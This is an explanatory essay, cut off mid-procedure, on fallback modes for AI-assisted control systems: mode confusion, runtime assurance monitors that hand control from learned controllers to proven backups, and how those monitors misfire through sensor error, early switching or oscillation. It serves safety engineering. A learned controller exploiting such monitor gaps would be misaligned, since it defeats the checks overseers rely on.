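# Safe fallback modes for AI-augmented systems and the mode confusion they can cause

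## What a fallback mode is, and how people lose track of the mode

A fallback mode is how a system is designed to operate when its normal means of control is unavailable or no longer trusted. For example, an air traffic controller's display might show where each climbing aircraft will be in five minutes, using climb rates from a program that has learned from past flights. If that program crashes, another takes over and looks the rates up in a fixed table. The display keeps the same layout and colours and still shows predicted tracks, but some of the predictions are now worse. The controller cannot see which ones, or that anything has changed.

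The example is invented, but *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) sets out a draft safety case for a similar design at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. That design is for flight planning and traffic flow, not a controller's radar screen. An AI module predicts climb and descent rates, and if it fails, the program that builds the flight path can fall back on a static database of aircraft performance. The users' interfaces stay as they were. None of the eighteen numbered requirements is to show staff when the database is in use, and the only alarm is for predictions that take too long. This may be defensible, since on some flights the database does as well as the AI, and staff can still check whether a flight path looks realistic. But on those requirements alone, a user cannot readily tell which method produced a given number.

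### The terms

AI-assisted operation is normal operation in which a learned component controls the system, recommends actions or gives warnings. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. The role of these components varies widely. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, at a middle level it suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at the highest level it acts alone and ignores the human.

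The AI now entering American air traffic management sits towards the lower end. The Federal Aviation Administration's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and forecasts traffic and conflicts before flights depart. Controllers still make the final decisions, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). Broderick (2026), in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, reports that the agency had taken its AI system nationwide by November. Controllers who lost a layer like this could presumably still separate aircraft, but they and the airlines would no longer have forecasts they had planned around.

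A deterministic system follows fixed rules or runs conventional software that gives the same output for the same input and state. Many fallbacks are deterministic, but some are not. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes a random fallback used in Oralytics, a digital health study. Whenever the algorithm could not retrieve its data, the fallback chose among the available interventions with equal probability.

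A degraded mode is any state in which service continues with some equipment, protection or information missing. SKYbrary's *Degraded Modes of Operation* (2025), an entry in an aviation safety reference, also includes staff shortages and procedures that no longer fit the situation. A fallback that offers less than the normal system is therefore a degraded mode, but many degraded modes are unplanned and arise when something breaks and staff work around it.

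SKYbrary holds that these workarounds should not jeopardise safety, given appropriate risk assessment. Johnson and Shea (2008), who studied four rail and air traffic accidents in *A Comparison of the Role of Degraded Modes of Operation*, hold that workarounds undermine safety. Much depends on whether anyone does the risk assessment. For *Scaring Engineers with Degraded Modes*, Johnson and Kilner worked with engineers at several European air traffic services. At one of the larger ones, the engineers generally believed that their established process covered most of these hazards, but they had often not carried out the assessments when the hazards were present.

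A degraded mode doesn't always affect the main system's output. Controllers told Johnson and Kilner that they would handle less traffic when the fallback system was down, even though the main system was working normally, because they had lost their backup.

Mode awareness is an operator's correct knowledge of the current mode, what it does and what it no longer does. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025), who study automated driving, define it more narrowly as awareness of which of a system's modes is active. For fallbacks, knowing what the mode no longer does matters most, because its name may not indicate which functions are missing.

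Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in, so the system behaves in a way the operator does not expect. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, found that researchers had been using the term loosely and gave it a formal definition. They treat a mode as the system's potential future behaviour, counting only what matters for safety, so two states are different modes only if that behaviour may differ. The controller's learned program and its replacement would therefore count as one mode only if no difference between their predictions could ever matter for safety. Under their definition, mode confusion occurs if the machine, as the user perceives it, can do something the user believes it cannot do, or can refuse to do something the user believes it must do.

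Bredereke and Lankenau also show that the surprise can come well after the mismatch. In their small example, a user gives a machine four inputs. After the second, the machine enters a mode that is missing from the user's mental picture. The third output still matches what the user expects, but the fourth does not. A controller could go much longer before being surprised, because the fixed table could give nearly the right answer for many aircraft before it fails to do so for one.

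A silent drop-out is the loss or replacement of a component without a clear signal to the people who rely on it. Engineers sometimes build this in deliberately. Johnson and Kilner heard about plans for "self-healing" systems, which move work to spare equipment without necessarily warning the operators. Microsoft notes in a design pattern for AI products that users may not notice an automated fallback if it differs little from the normal system. If users would notice, Microsoft leaves designers to consider whether to explain the change.

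The National Research Council's ten levels can be used to classify such designs. At level seven, the computer acts and then necessarily informs the human, while at level eight it informs the human only if asked. The Council wrote the scale for decisions and control actions, but it also applies to automatic mode changes because they are actions too. A system that shows a mode change only on a status page, which somebody must think to open, is at level eight.

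### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

A fallback has five steps: detecting the fault, deciding to switch, transferring control, working in the reduced mode, and returning to normal. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with all five, in which a large language model plans observations for a solar telescope in China. The model runs remotely, and a monitor keeps testing whether it responds. After three failed tests in a row, each with a five-second limit, the system drops to a lower level within a minute. The first fallback is meant to be a smaller model on a local computer, but the hardware for it is not yet in place. If that level also fails, the telescope's older rule-based scheduler takes over, followed by a human observer if the scheduler fails. A single successful call to the remote model restores full operation.

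The telescope's monitor detects when the model fails to respond, but not when it gives a bad response. Tong and colleagues rely on software and hardware that check every command against physical limits to catch bad responses. These checks protect the instrument, though a harmless but useless observation could presumably still get through.

Slow decline is harder to catch. *Machines that know they are aging* (2026) reports simulations of an autonomous marine vehicle that performed well early in a long mission, then steadily worse as its battery and sensors wore out. No single fault occurred that would have set off ordinary diagnostics. Monitoring therefore has to check a component's output as well as whether it is running. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* suggests checking whether the algorithm made its decisions at the right times, from the right inputs and by the intended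 logic. Krastev asks that the AI module return an error code when it can detect that its prediction is bad, and that the program receiving the prediction also test it independently.

Next, someone has to set the threshold for switching. According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), that means trading off missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. A fallback that starts too late, which Microsoft lists as a pitfall, may not help. If it starts much too early, the marine vehicle could waste its remaining capacity in a cautious safe mode. *Assured autonomy* proposes a graded response, in which a breach first narrows what the system may do, repeated breaches bring in a conservative policy, and a lasting high risk requires a human to authorise each action. This avoids one abrupt switch but gives the operator more modes to keep track of.

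The transfer can fail because the person or software taking over is not ready. Microsoft notes that hand-off signals to people may be unclear, unnoticeable or late, and that users may not know how to take over or what to do afterwards. Backup software may be unavailable because of a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both the main system and its backup. In Krastev's design, the AI module and the program that would consult the database share the same memory, disk and processor. The safety case assumes that running out of these would affect both, so the older calculation could fail despite having worked for years.

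The transfer itself can also be dangerous. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a heavy load. Stopping at once may be the wrong response, because the robot may first need to secure the object or reach a stable position.

A system in its reduced mode can perform only as well as its remaining parts allow. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency for letting users turn an AI component on and off, lists this dependence on the non-AI parts as a drawback. Those parts can decay while nobody uses them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the manual process deteriorate. Even a working backup can cause a problem, according to Johnson and Kilner, because it makes it possible to keep accepting a full workload when that is unwise.

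Returning to normal operation gets less attention than it deserves. The telescope's system leaves full operation after three failures and returns after one success, so an unsteady network connection could send it back and forth, changing the planner each time. *Physical AI* calls for evidence that the cause of the trouble has gone before normal operation resumes. The main system may also go unrestored because nobody knows it failed. Johnson and Kilner warn that in self-healing equipment, the spare hides the fault, so engineers do not repair it and the service continues without a spare.

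### Three kinds of mode confusion

The simplest kind of mode confusion is not knowing that the mode has changed. Bredereke and Lankenau describe a well-known incident with an MD-88 airliner. The captain had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, but an adjustment to the vertical speed disarmed that setting without the pilot's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past that altitude. A signal that the mode has changed can prevent this, but people miss signals that their senses cannot detect and signals that they detect but are too busy to take in.

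An operator may instead know the mode but not what it omits. Johnson and Kilner see something like this in the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, where controllers did not fully appreciate how engineering changes had affected their systems. A better alarm would do little in such cases. If the controller in the opening example saw the word "fallback" on the display, they would know the mode had changed but would still need to know which predictions had become less reliable.

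Another kind of error is an action that would be correct in a different mode. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The crew could not see the ground at night in poor weather, and the crash killed 87 people. They were also mistaken about the mode, so the kinds of error overlap, but here the display showed the number they had in mind and gave them no reason to doubt it.

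One remedy is to make the same action mean the same thing in both modes. Bredereke and Lankenau describe a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles on its own. A user who did not notice the detour would keep the joystick pointing forward and end up off course. The software therefore turns the wheelchair back to its original heading after the obstacle if the joystick has not moved.

Johnson and Kilner observe that staff learn a fallback system more easily when its screens look like the main system's, but may then be confused about which system they are using. They suggest letting staff display both systems at once, so that inconsistencies show up.

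### Deterministic does not mean safe

A fixed program can still be unsafe. Engineers can read its rules and repeat its tests, and Bredereke and Lankenau recommend deterministic behaviour because it leaves the user fewer possibilities to keep in mind. But if a rule is wrong, the program gives the same wrong answer every time. A program with sound rules can also be given a mistaken instruction, as happened near Strasbourg, where the autopilot flew the descent it was set to fly.

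Rules can be incomplete as well. The telescope's older scheduler recognises only clear and cloudy skies, although partial cloud is common at its coastal site. Tong and colleagues argue that such systems cover only situations listed in advance, and would struggle with, say, a solar flare during partial cloud and moderate wind. They had reason to stress this because they were building the replacement, but the point is hard to dispute. The National Research Council describes how a construction worker cut the power supply to a New York air traffic facility with a backhoe, and doubts that any reliability analyst would have predicted it.

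Fixed rules can also work from bad data. Krastev names take-off mass as one of the quantities that planners cannot assess correctly a few hours before a flight. A formula that uses the mass to calculate climb rate will give a wrong rate whenever the mass is wrong.

Even a deterministic fallback can be unpredictable to its user. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that if the user cannot perceive the events that trigger a rule, the machine's behaviour looks like an arbitrary choice, however strictly the program follows its rules.

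### Stopping safely or carrying on

A fail-safe design responds to a failure by moving to a state in which it can do no harm, usually a stop. For example, when an obstacle is dangerously close, the robotic wheelchair's safety module sets the target speed to zero. A fail-operational design keeps providing the service after a failure, perhaps at a lower standard. Air traffic control needs much of its design to be fail-operational, because aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a repair. Krastev's design is fail-operational when only the AI module fails.

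Whether a fallback mode stops the system or keeps it running affects mode awareness. People in a wheelchair will notice that it has stopped, though they may wonder why. When a service keeps running, its users have much less reason to ask whether something has changed.

Designers and safety specialists hold four main views on what should take over. The first is that control should pass to a simple controller that engineers have already proven, as in runtime assurance, where a monitor switches to it before safety is lost. The second is that trained people should take over, because they can handle situations that no rule covers. The third is that the system should stop or carry less traffic until its normal equipment is working again. The fourth is that the backup should run all the time, so that it is already working when the main system fails. Most of the relevant rail and air traffic records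 concern conventional software, so any implications for AI have to be inferred.

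## First view: a simple, proven controller should take over

Testing cannot cover every situation a learned controller will meet, so testing alone cannot show that it will never do something dangerous. It may still be the best controller available nearly all of the time. Runtime assurance is a way to use it anyway, with a monitor and a simpler, proven controller as a backup.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). He examined how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the effort available to get it right. He also questioned the belief, held by many engineers, that software becomes more robust when several teams write different versions of it.

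A simple program can be made more reliable than a complex one with the same effort. Lecture slides based on *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Sha of the University of Illinois, give the usual formula for the chance that a program runs for time t without failing: R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Suppose that λ rises in proportion to complexity and falls in proportion to effort, and that spending the whole budget on one program gives λt = 0.1. That program would succeed about 90% of the time. If three teams split the budget equally to write three versions, each has λt = 0.3 and succeeds only 74% of the time. Even if the versions fail independently, at least two of the three will work only 83% of the time, which is worse than the single program. A program a tenth as complex, built with the whole budget, would succeed 99% of the time. It could not do the whole job, but it might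 be able to do the part that safety depends on.

Sorting a list is an easy case. A fast new program, which may have bugs, sorts the list, and a check tests whether the items are in order and none are missing. If the check fails, a slow method already proven correct sorts the original list again, so the final answer is right however bad the new program is. A moving vehicle is harder because nobody can put it back where it was and try again. Sha therefore uses forward recovery, in which the backup carries on from whatever state the system has reached. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still cope with that state.

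### The parts of the design

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

The unproven controller runs the system in normal operation. It can be a neural network, a complicated conventional program or a person, and the safety proof doesn't depend on how well it performs. This is a large practical advantage with AI, because a developer can retrain the model every week without redoing the safety argument, as long as the rest of the system stays the same.

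The proven controller only has to keep the system safe once it takes over; it doesn't have to finish the trip. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) give a simulated self-driving car a backup that only brakes. The backup finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric method that involves no learning, and it doesn't distinguish pedestrians from posts. But the method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. From this, engineers can work out the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time for an obstacle of a given height. Nobody can give such a guarantee for the learned driver, although it is far better at driving.

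The monitor also needs to be proven correct, because a faulty one could leave the AI in charge for too long. This is another reason to keep the monitor simple.

The pattern now has wide support. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by fourteen specialists, makes Simplex the last line of defence for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that aviation guidance and research on spacecraft both place a learned component behind an independent monitor. Their company builds a system on this principle, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also acknowledge that their sources, which include nuclear guidance, range from a proposed rule to research papers and do not form a single certification regime.

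### Why the monitor cannot wait for the edge of safety

Let x stand for the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The safe set S contains every state that meets the safety requirement. For a train that must not pass a certain point, the state consists of the distance d left to that point and the speed v, so

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ 0}.

The recoverable set R contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe:

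R = {x : if the proven controller takes over at x, the state stays in S from then on}.

Every state in R is also in S, but some states in S are not in R. For example, a train that is 50 m from the point and travelling at 20 m/s has not yet broken the rule, but it will if its brakes need 200 m to stop it.

The monitor also has to allow for what happens between checks. Suppose it checks every Δ seconds, and let F(x, Δ) be all the states the system could reach before the next check, whatever the unproven controller does within its physical limits. The switching condition is then:

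leave the unproven controller in charge if F(x, Δ) ⊆ R; otherwise switch now.

Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the condition holds, the system will still be in R at the next check. If the condition fails, the proven controller takes over from a state in R and, by definition, keeps the system in S. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves S.

In this example, the train is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. Braking from speed v at this rate takes v²/2 metres, so the train needs 200 m to stop. The AI that drives it can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.5 s.

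A monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set brakes when the train reaches the point, and the train stops 200 m beyond it. Waiting for the edge of the recoverable set is much better but still too late. Suppose a check finds the train exactly 200 m from the point and leaves the AI in charge. In the worst case, the AI accelerates for the next half-second, and the train covers 10.1 m and reaches 20.25 m/s. At that speed it needs 205.0 m to stop but has only 189.9 m left, so it passes the point at about 5.5 m/s and stops 15 m beyond it.

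The monitor must therefore add the 10.1 m the train may travel before the next check to the 205.0 m it may then need to brake. If the train is closer than about 215 m at a check, the monitor has to switch at once. Checking more often reduces the extra distance, and a check every 0.1 s lowers the threshold to about 203 m.

The train's recoverable set has a simple formula, but most systems' sets do not. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this for a fighter aircraft by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state, over and over during the flight. Let φ(θ, x) be the state that the manoeuvre would reach after θ seconds, and let h be the margin to the nearest limit, which is negative if the aircraft breaks the limit. Let h_b be zero or more once the aircraft is in a region where the manoeuvre can keep it safe indefinitely. They compute

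h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for θ between 0 and T }.

If h_I(x) is zero or more, the manoeuvre would stay within every limit for T seconds and end somewhere safe, so x is recoverable. The computer only has to test the aircraft's current state, not map the whole recoverable set, which would be impractical for a model with eight state variables like theirs.

### Fighter aircraft

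The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in the American F-16. Here the unproven controller is the pilot. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, says it was built because flying into the ground while still in control of the aircraft accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Most earlier systems only warned the pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), who helped develop Auto GCAS, argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that another large fall in accidents would need a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then gives control back.

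Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the software compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If a collision is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. In one case a student pilot blacked out during a hard manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning, but the system had begun to recover the aircraft by the time the student came round. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported this as the fourth confirmed save.

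According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, testing of the software that finished in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those tests were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 550. More than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the software in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

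These save counts come from organisations that helped build the system, and they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. Avoiding the ground also suits the method unusually well, because the ground does not move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

Singletary and colleagues tested a more ambitious system, called Guardrails, in September 2024. They fitted it to the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments, and set limits on altitude, position and g-force. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching abruptly, the software blended the pilot's command with the backup's:

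command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

λ is close to zero far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. It reaches 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, where the backup has full control. The constant β determines how sharply control passes between them.

The system passed all 14 test points, although the pilot was deliberately trying to break the limits. In one test it held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor. However, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded less neatly than the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, and the system began to intervene rather far from the floor.

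These flights are good evidence that the method can contain a hostile controller in a real aircraft, but that controller was a person following a test plan. Learned controllers can fail in stranger ways, though in principle this should not matter because the proof covers any command. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.

### A learned controller on a delivery robot

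Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use a neural network as the unproven controller. Their wheeled robot, a prototype for delivering parcels along pavements, must stay within 1 m of a planned path for safety. The backup controller is a simple rule that steers the robot towards a point a little way ahead on the path. They used two versions, with target speeds of 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s.

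Software worked out the recoverable set before the robot moved. It divided the possible errors in position and heading into small cells, then calculated where the backup would take the robot from each cell on bends of different sharpness. It kept a cell only if the whole calculated path stayed within 1 m of the planned path and ended close to it. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. While the robot drives, the monitor only has to estimate how sharply the path bends ahead and look up the matching cells. Every 0.05 s, it predicts where the current command would take the robot and checks whether the backup could recover from there. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

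In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor only needed to look 0.05 s ahead. The researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. The same setting failed on the physical robot. With similar faults on circular paths, the robot ended up between 5.4 and 11.4 m off its path, depending on the setup.

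The equations assume that the robot responds to a command at once and that its wheels never slip. A longer look-ahead made up for this. With a 0.5 s look-ahead, the robot exceeded the 1 m limit in 3 of 129 interventions, all three in the setup that combined the two backups. With 0.75 s, it stayed within 0.69 m in all 70 interventions.

The neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, then drove three runs on an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. Jumps in the planned path triggered the backup at the start and end of the route. Elsewhere, the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

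The neural network made few mistakes in those three runs, so they are little evidence of how the system would handle a serious one. The reversed steering was a much harder test. It also shows how much depends on how well the equations match the machine. The researchers chose the look-ahead by experiment, so the case for the physical robot rests partly on testing, which the proof was supposed to make less necessary. They suggest building wheel slip and delays into the original calculation, which would be a better solution if it is practical.

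### When the monitor has the wrong information

The proof assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the system's state and the backup's performance. If either is wrong, the train could overrun even though the monitor follows its rule correctly. If the train is 20 m closer to the point than its sensors indicate, it could overrun by 20 m. If the rails are greasy and the brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s², stopping from 20.25 m/s takes 256 m instead of 205 m, and the train could overrun by 51 m.

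If engineers know the largest possible error, they can allow for it. A 20 m position error moves the train's threshold from 215 to 235 m. Errors without a known limit are harder to handle. Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary, though their guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" or "degraded" when their output can't be trusted, and a monitor could treat such a report as a reason to switch. That helps only if the component can detect the problem. An undetected sensor error will mislead the monitor, and it may mislead the backup too if both rely on that sensor.

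Even with a working sensor, Jäger and colleagues' monitor can misjudge a bend in the path, which it estimates from nearby points. If it uses few points, noise can make a gentle path look sharply curved and trigger the backup unnecessarily, but if it uses many, it can miss a sharp bend. On the physical robot, they used many points to avoid false alarms and accepted some risk of missing a bend.

These problems weaken the claim that the design is proven safe more than they weaken the case for using it. A train without a monitor would run on the same greasy rails, and if its AI misjudged them, nothing would correct it. But anyone who calls a vehicle provably safe should state which sensor and braking errors the proof allows for.

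### Switching too early

A monitor with generous margins will sometimes take control when nothing is wrong, but a safety layer can also prevent collisions. Bansal and colleagues made their learned driver ignore obstacles by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it.

They then put the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, where it was no threat. The learned driver alone finished all ten runs safely. With a safety layer that didn't account for lanes, the car braked to a halt in nine of the ten.

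To remedy this, they let the safety layer use the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes are. The car then finished seven runs out of ten, still without a collision. Using that estimate breaks the usual rule that a safety layer should not rely on unproven software. They argue that the car needs correct lane information anyway, because a car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does.

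Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the system is more likely to fail with the new safety layer than with the original one. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes a system failure, f₂ the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The chance of failure is then f₁ with the original safety layer and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one. If f₁ is 0.2 and the others are 0.5, it rises from 20% to 40%, compared with 60% for no safety layer at all. How often both functions fail together therefore matters a great deal. Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither feeds into the other, but both are outputs of one learned model that uses the same camera and laser scanner, so a single cause could plausibly affect both.

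Another option is to tell the AI about the danger and let it propose a new action before the backup steps in. In a separate simulation with a different planner, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. A better backup also helps by enlarging the recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues' slower backup could recover from more states than their faster one. Starting each recovery with the slower backup and changing to the faster one when possible let the main controller stray 0.44 m on average before a backup took over, a modest gain for the extra complexity over the 0.41 m and 0.39 m achieved with each backup alone.

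### Switching back and forth

If the monitor uses the same threshold to take control from the AI and to give it back, control can switch back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose a check finds the train 215 m from the point at 20 m/s, just inside the threshold, and the monitor applies the brakes. Half a second later the train is 205.1 m away at 19.5 m/s. At that speed the threshold is only 204.8 m, so the monitor returns control to the AI. The AI accelerates, and at the next check the monitor applies the brakes again, the third switch in one second.

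The standard remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. If the monitor returns control only once the train has 5 m more than the threshold, the brakes stay on for about seven seconds, until the train has slowed to 13 m/s, which makes the journey slower. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well within a core region around its path. Tightening that condition further made no consistent difference in simulation, apparently because the core region was already far from the edge of the recoverable set.

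Blending avoids abrupt switches, but Jäger and colleagues object that two controllers' commands can partly cancel each other out and that the mixture is hard to certify. Singletary and colleagues prove that their blend keeps the aircraft within its limits, under their simplified model of the aircraft. They do not guarantee a smooth flight, and the aircraft bobbed near the altitude limits. They could reduce the bobbing by giving the backup more control near a limit, but chose to leave more with the pilot.

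### Tasks with no simple safe controller

A train can brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. It can turn back at a constant altitude if nothing else is in the way. Singletary and colleagues note that avoiding nearby aircraft would need a different backup, one that takes evasive action. For an air traffic controller with twenty aircraft on the screen, it is hard to think of a simple response that would be safe for all of them.

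Systems that only give advice raise a different problem. A bad climb prediction in a design like Krastev's may lead a person or another program to make a worse decision later, but it does not move the aircraft directly. A monitor could reject a climb rate the aircraft cannot physically achieve, but it would accept a wrong rate that was plausible.

The safety requirement may also leave out much of what matters. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that would make it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run short of fuel, without necessarily causing a collision. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted the mission's progress raised this to 73%.

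So engineers can put more into the safe set, within limits. In that experiment the backup mostly kept to its lane and slowed down, which protects the car but may not get it to a missed checkpoint. A backup that could complete any mission would be a second full planner and much harder to verify. It is more defensible to use runtime assurance for the parts of a task that have a simple safe action, and to rely on something else for the rest.

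### The operator is outside the proof

In the train example, the state x includes distance and speed but not what the driver believes is happening. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers cannot list in advance everything people might do, and that the assumptions behind a guarantee can stop holding once a system is in use.

Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that the person is another unproven controller. The proof covers any command, including a foolish or hostile one, and the F-16 pilot's attempts to break the limits are good evidence for this. But the reply works only while the monitor can overrule the person. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, and in one of the Guardrails tests the pilot took over and ended the experiment. After an override, safety depends on the person's understanding of the situation, which may be poor if the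 switch came as a surprise.

Designing for comfort may make this worse. Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to feel no abrupt changes, and they tuned the backup using pilots' comments on how it felt. This makes the system more pleasant to fly, but a gradual change is presumably easier to miss. The mode also doesn't change at a single moment, because the pilot may have most of the control, then half, then very little.

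A driver whose train has braked early faces a simpler version of the problem. If the driver believes the AI is still in charge, they may mistake the braking for a fault in the AI or the brakes. They could then think it reasonable to turn off the monitor, which would remove the protection that had just worked.

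## Second view: trained people should take over

The main reason to make people the fallback when no simple action is safe is that they can make new plans. A trained person can telephone a colleague, look out of the window, and hear that a pilot is confused, while a backup controller can take only the few actions its designers gave it, such as braking or pulling up.

### How air traffic controllers cope with failures

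Edwards and Lee (2018), in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, interviewed 12 retired American air traffic controllers for NASA, who had 27 years' experience on average. Each controller spent an hour describing failures and bad weather they had handled, then another hour on imagined situations in a sector with 20 aircraft. In one, they lost datalink, which sends instructions to the cockpit as text. In another, a thunderstorm blocked several routes, and in the last, both happened at once.

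When equipment failed, the controllers tried to replace its function. If they lost communications, they looked for a neighbouring sector or control centre that could take over. One controller said the first priority after a failure was to make sure the aircraft were separated, and the second was to get them out of the sector as quickly as possible. Controllers who kept working with reduced equipment left larger gaps between aircraft.

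The controllers had a similar order of preference when a storm left them little airspace. They first separated aircraft by altitude, because this needs the least watching. If that wasn't possible, they turned aircraft, then adjusted their speed and spacing. They borrowed airspace from colleagues only after trying most other options. Edwards and Lee point out that nearly all these methods give the controller more time or space.

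A controller doesn't need one action that is safe for all twenty aircraft, because they can choose a different action for each.

People can also recognise a failure that a monitor would miss. Edwards and Lee use the term "functional failure" for a tool that still works but no longer does its job. Controllers told them that datalink would be inadequate in a thunderstorm, when controllers need to speak to pilots directly. Datalink would still be running, so there may be no alarm, but an experienced controller knows to stop relying on it.

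The same interviews show the limits of relying on trained people to take over. One controller said that losing datalink at peak traffic "would push me over the edge". Another was handling about 17 or 18 flights in poor weather when maintenance staff took down part of the radar system, leaving only basic radar returns. The controller kept the aircraft apart but believed that looking away even briefly would have meant losing track of them. Several controllers said a single failure was routine and the danger came from multiple small problems at once.

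Interviews with twelve volunteers about their own careers cannot show how often controllers succeed. The volunteers would probably remember a failure they handled well more readily than one they never noticed. The interviews are much better evidence of what controllers try to do and of the conditions in which they expect to struggle.

A recent outage gives some support to this view. On 13 November 2026, a router malfunction caused intermittent radio and radar outages across the United States. Hurt (2026) reports in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* that controllers had to work out what was wrong while getting about 3,500 aircraft safely to the ground. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that "when the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do".

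The Überlingen collision shows that this claim is too strong if taken literally. Officials also stopped departures nationwide, which kept the controllers' workload from growing. The union, which represents about 20,000 people, was arguing for more spending on controllers' pay, working conditions and equipment. Still, the controllers did land the aircraft with unreliable radios, and probably no automatic fallback now in use could have done so.

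If people are the fallback, it makes sense to check that they can do the job. One proposal would require an organisation to prove it can run a system without AI before it lets AI run it. A chemical plant, for example, might have to operate for 72 hours with the AI switched off, while assessors measure errors and how long staff take to bring the plant under stable manual control. The organisation would then repeat the test regularly, because a pass before the AI is introduced is weak evidence of what staff will be able to do five years later.

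This is a good idea, although a planned test is easier than a real failure. Staff know it is coming and that the AI is off, and they may have extra colleagues on duty. A test that begins without warning during a busy shift would be more informative but could be dangerous, so much of the testing would have to take place in simulators.

### Passing a signal at danger

British railways have a long-established procedure for letting people take over from protective equipment. Normally, an interlocking prevents a signaller from clearing a signal unless the route is safe. It checks, for example, that level crossings are closed to road traffic and that points (the movable rails that direct trains between tracks) are in position. If a check fails, the signal stays red, or "at danger".

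Sometimes the signal stays red because the equipment is faulty. The signaller can then authorise the driver to pass it:

1. The train stops at the red signal, and the driver contacts the signaller.
2. The signaller checks that the line is clear and safe, that the points are correctly set, and that any controlled level crossing is closed to road traffic. Route cards in the signal box list what each movement requires.
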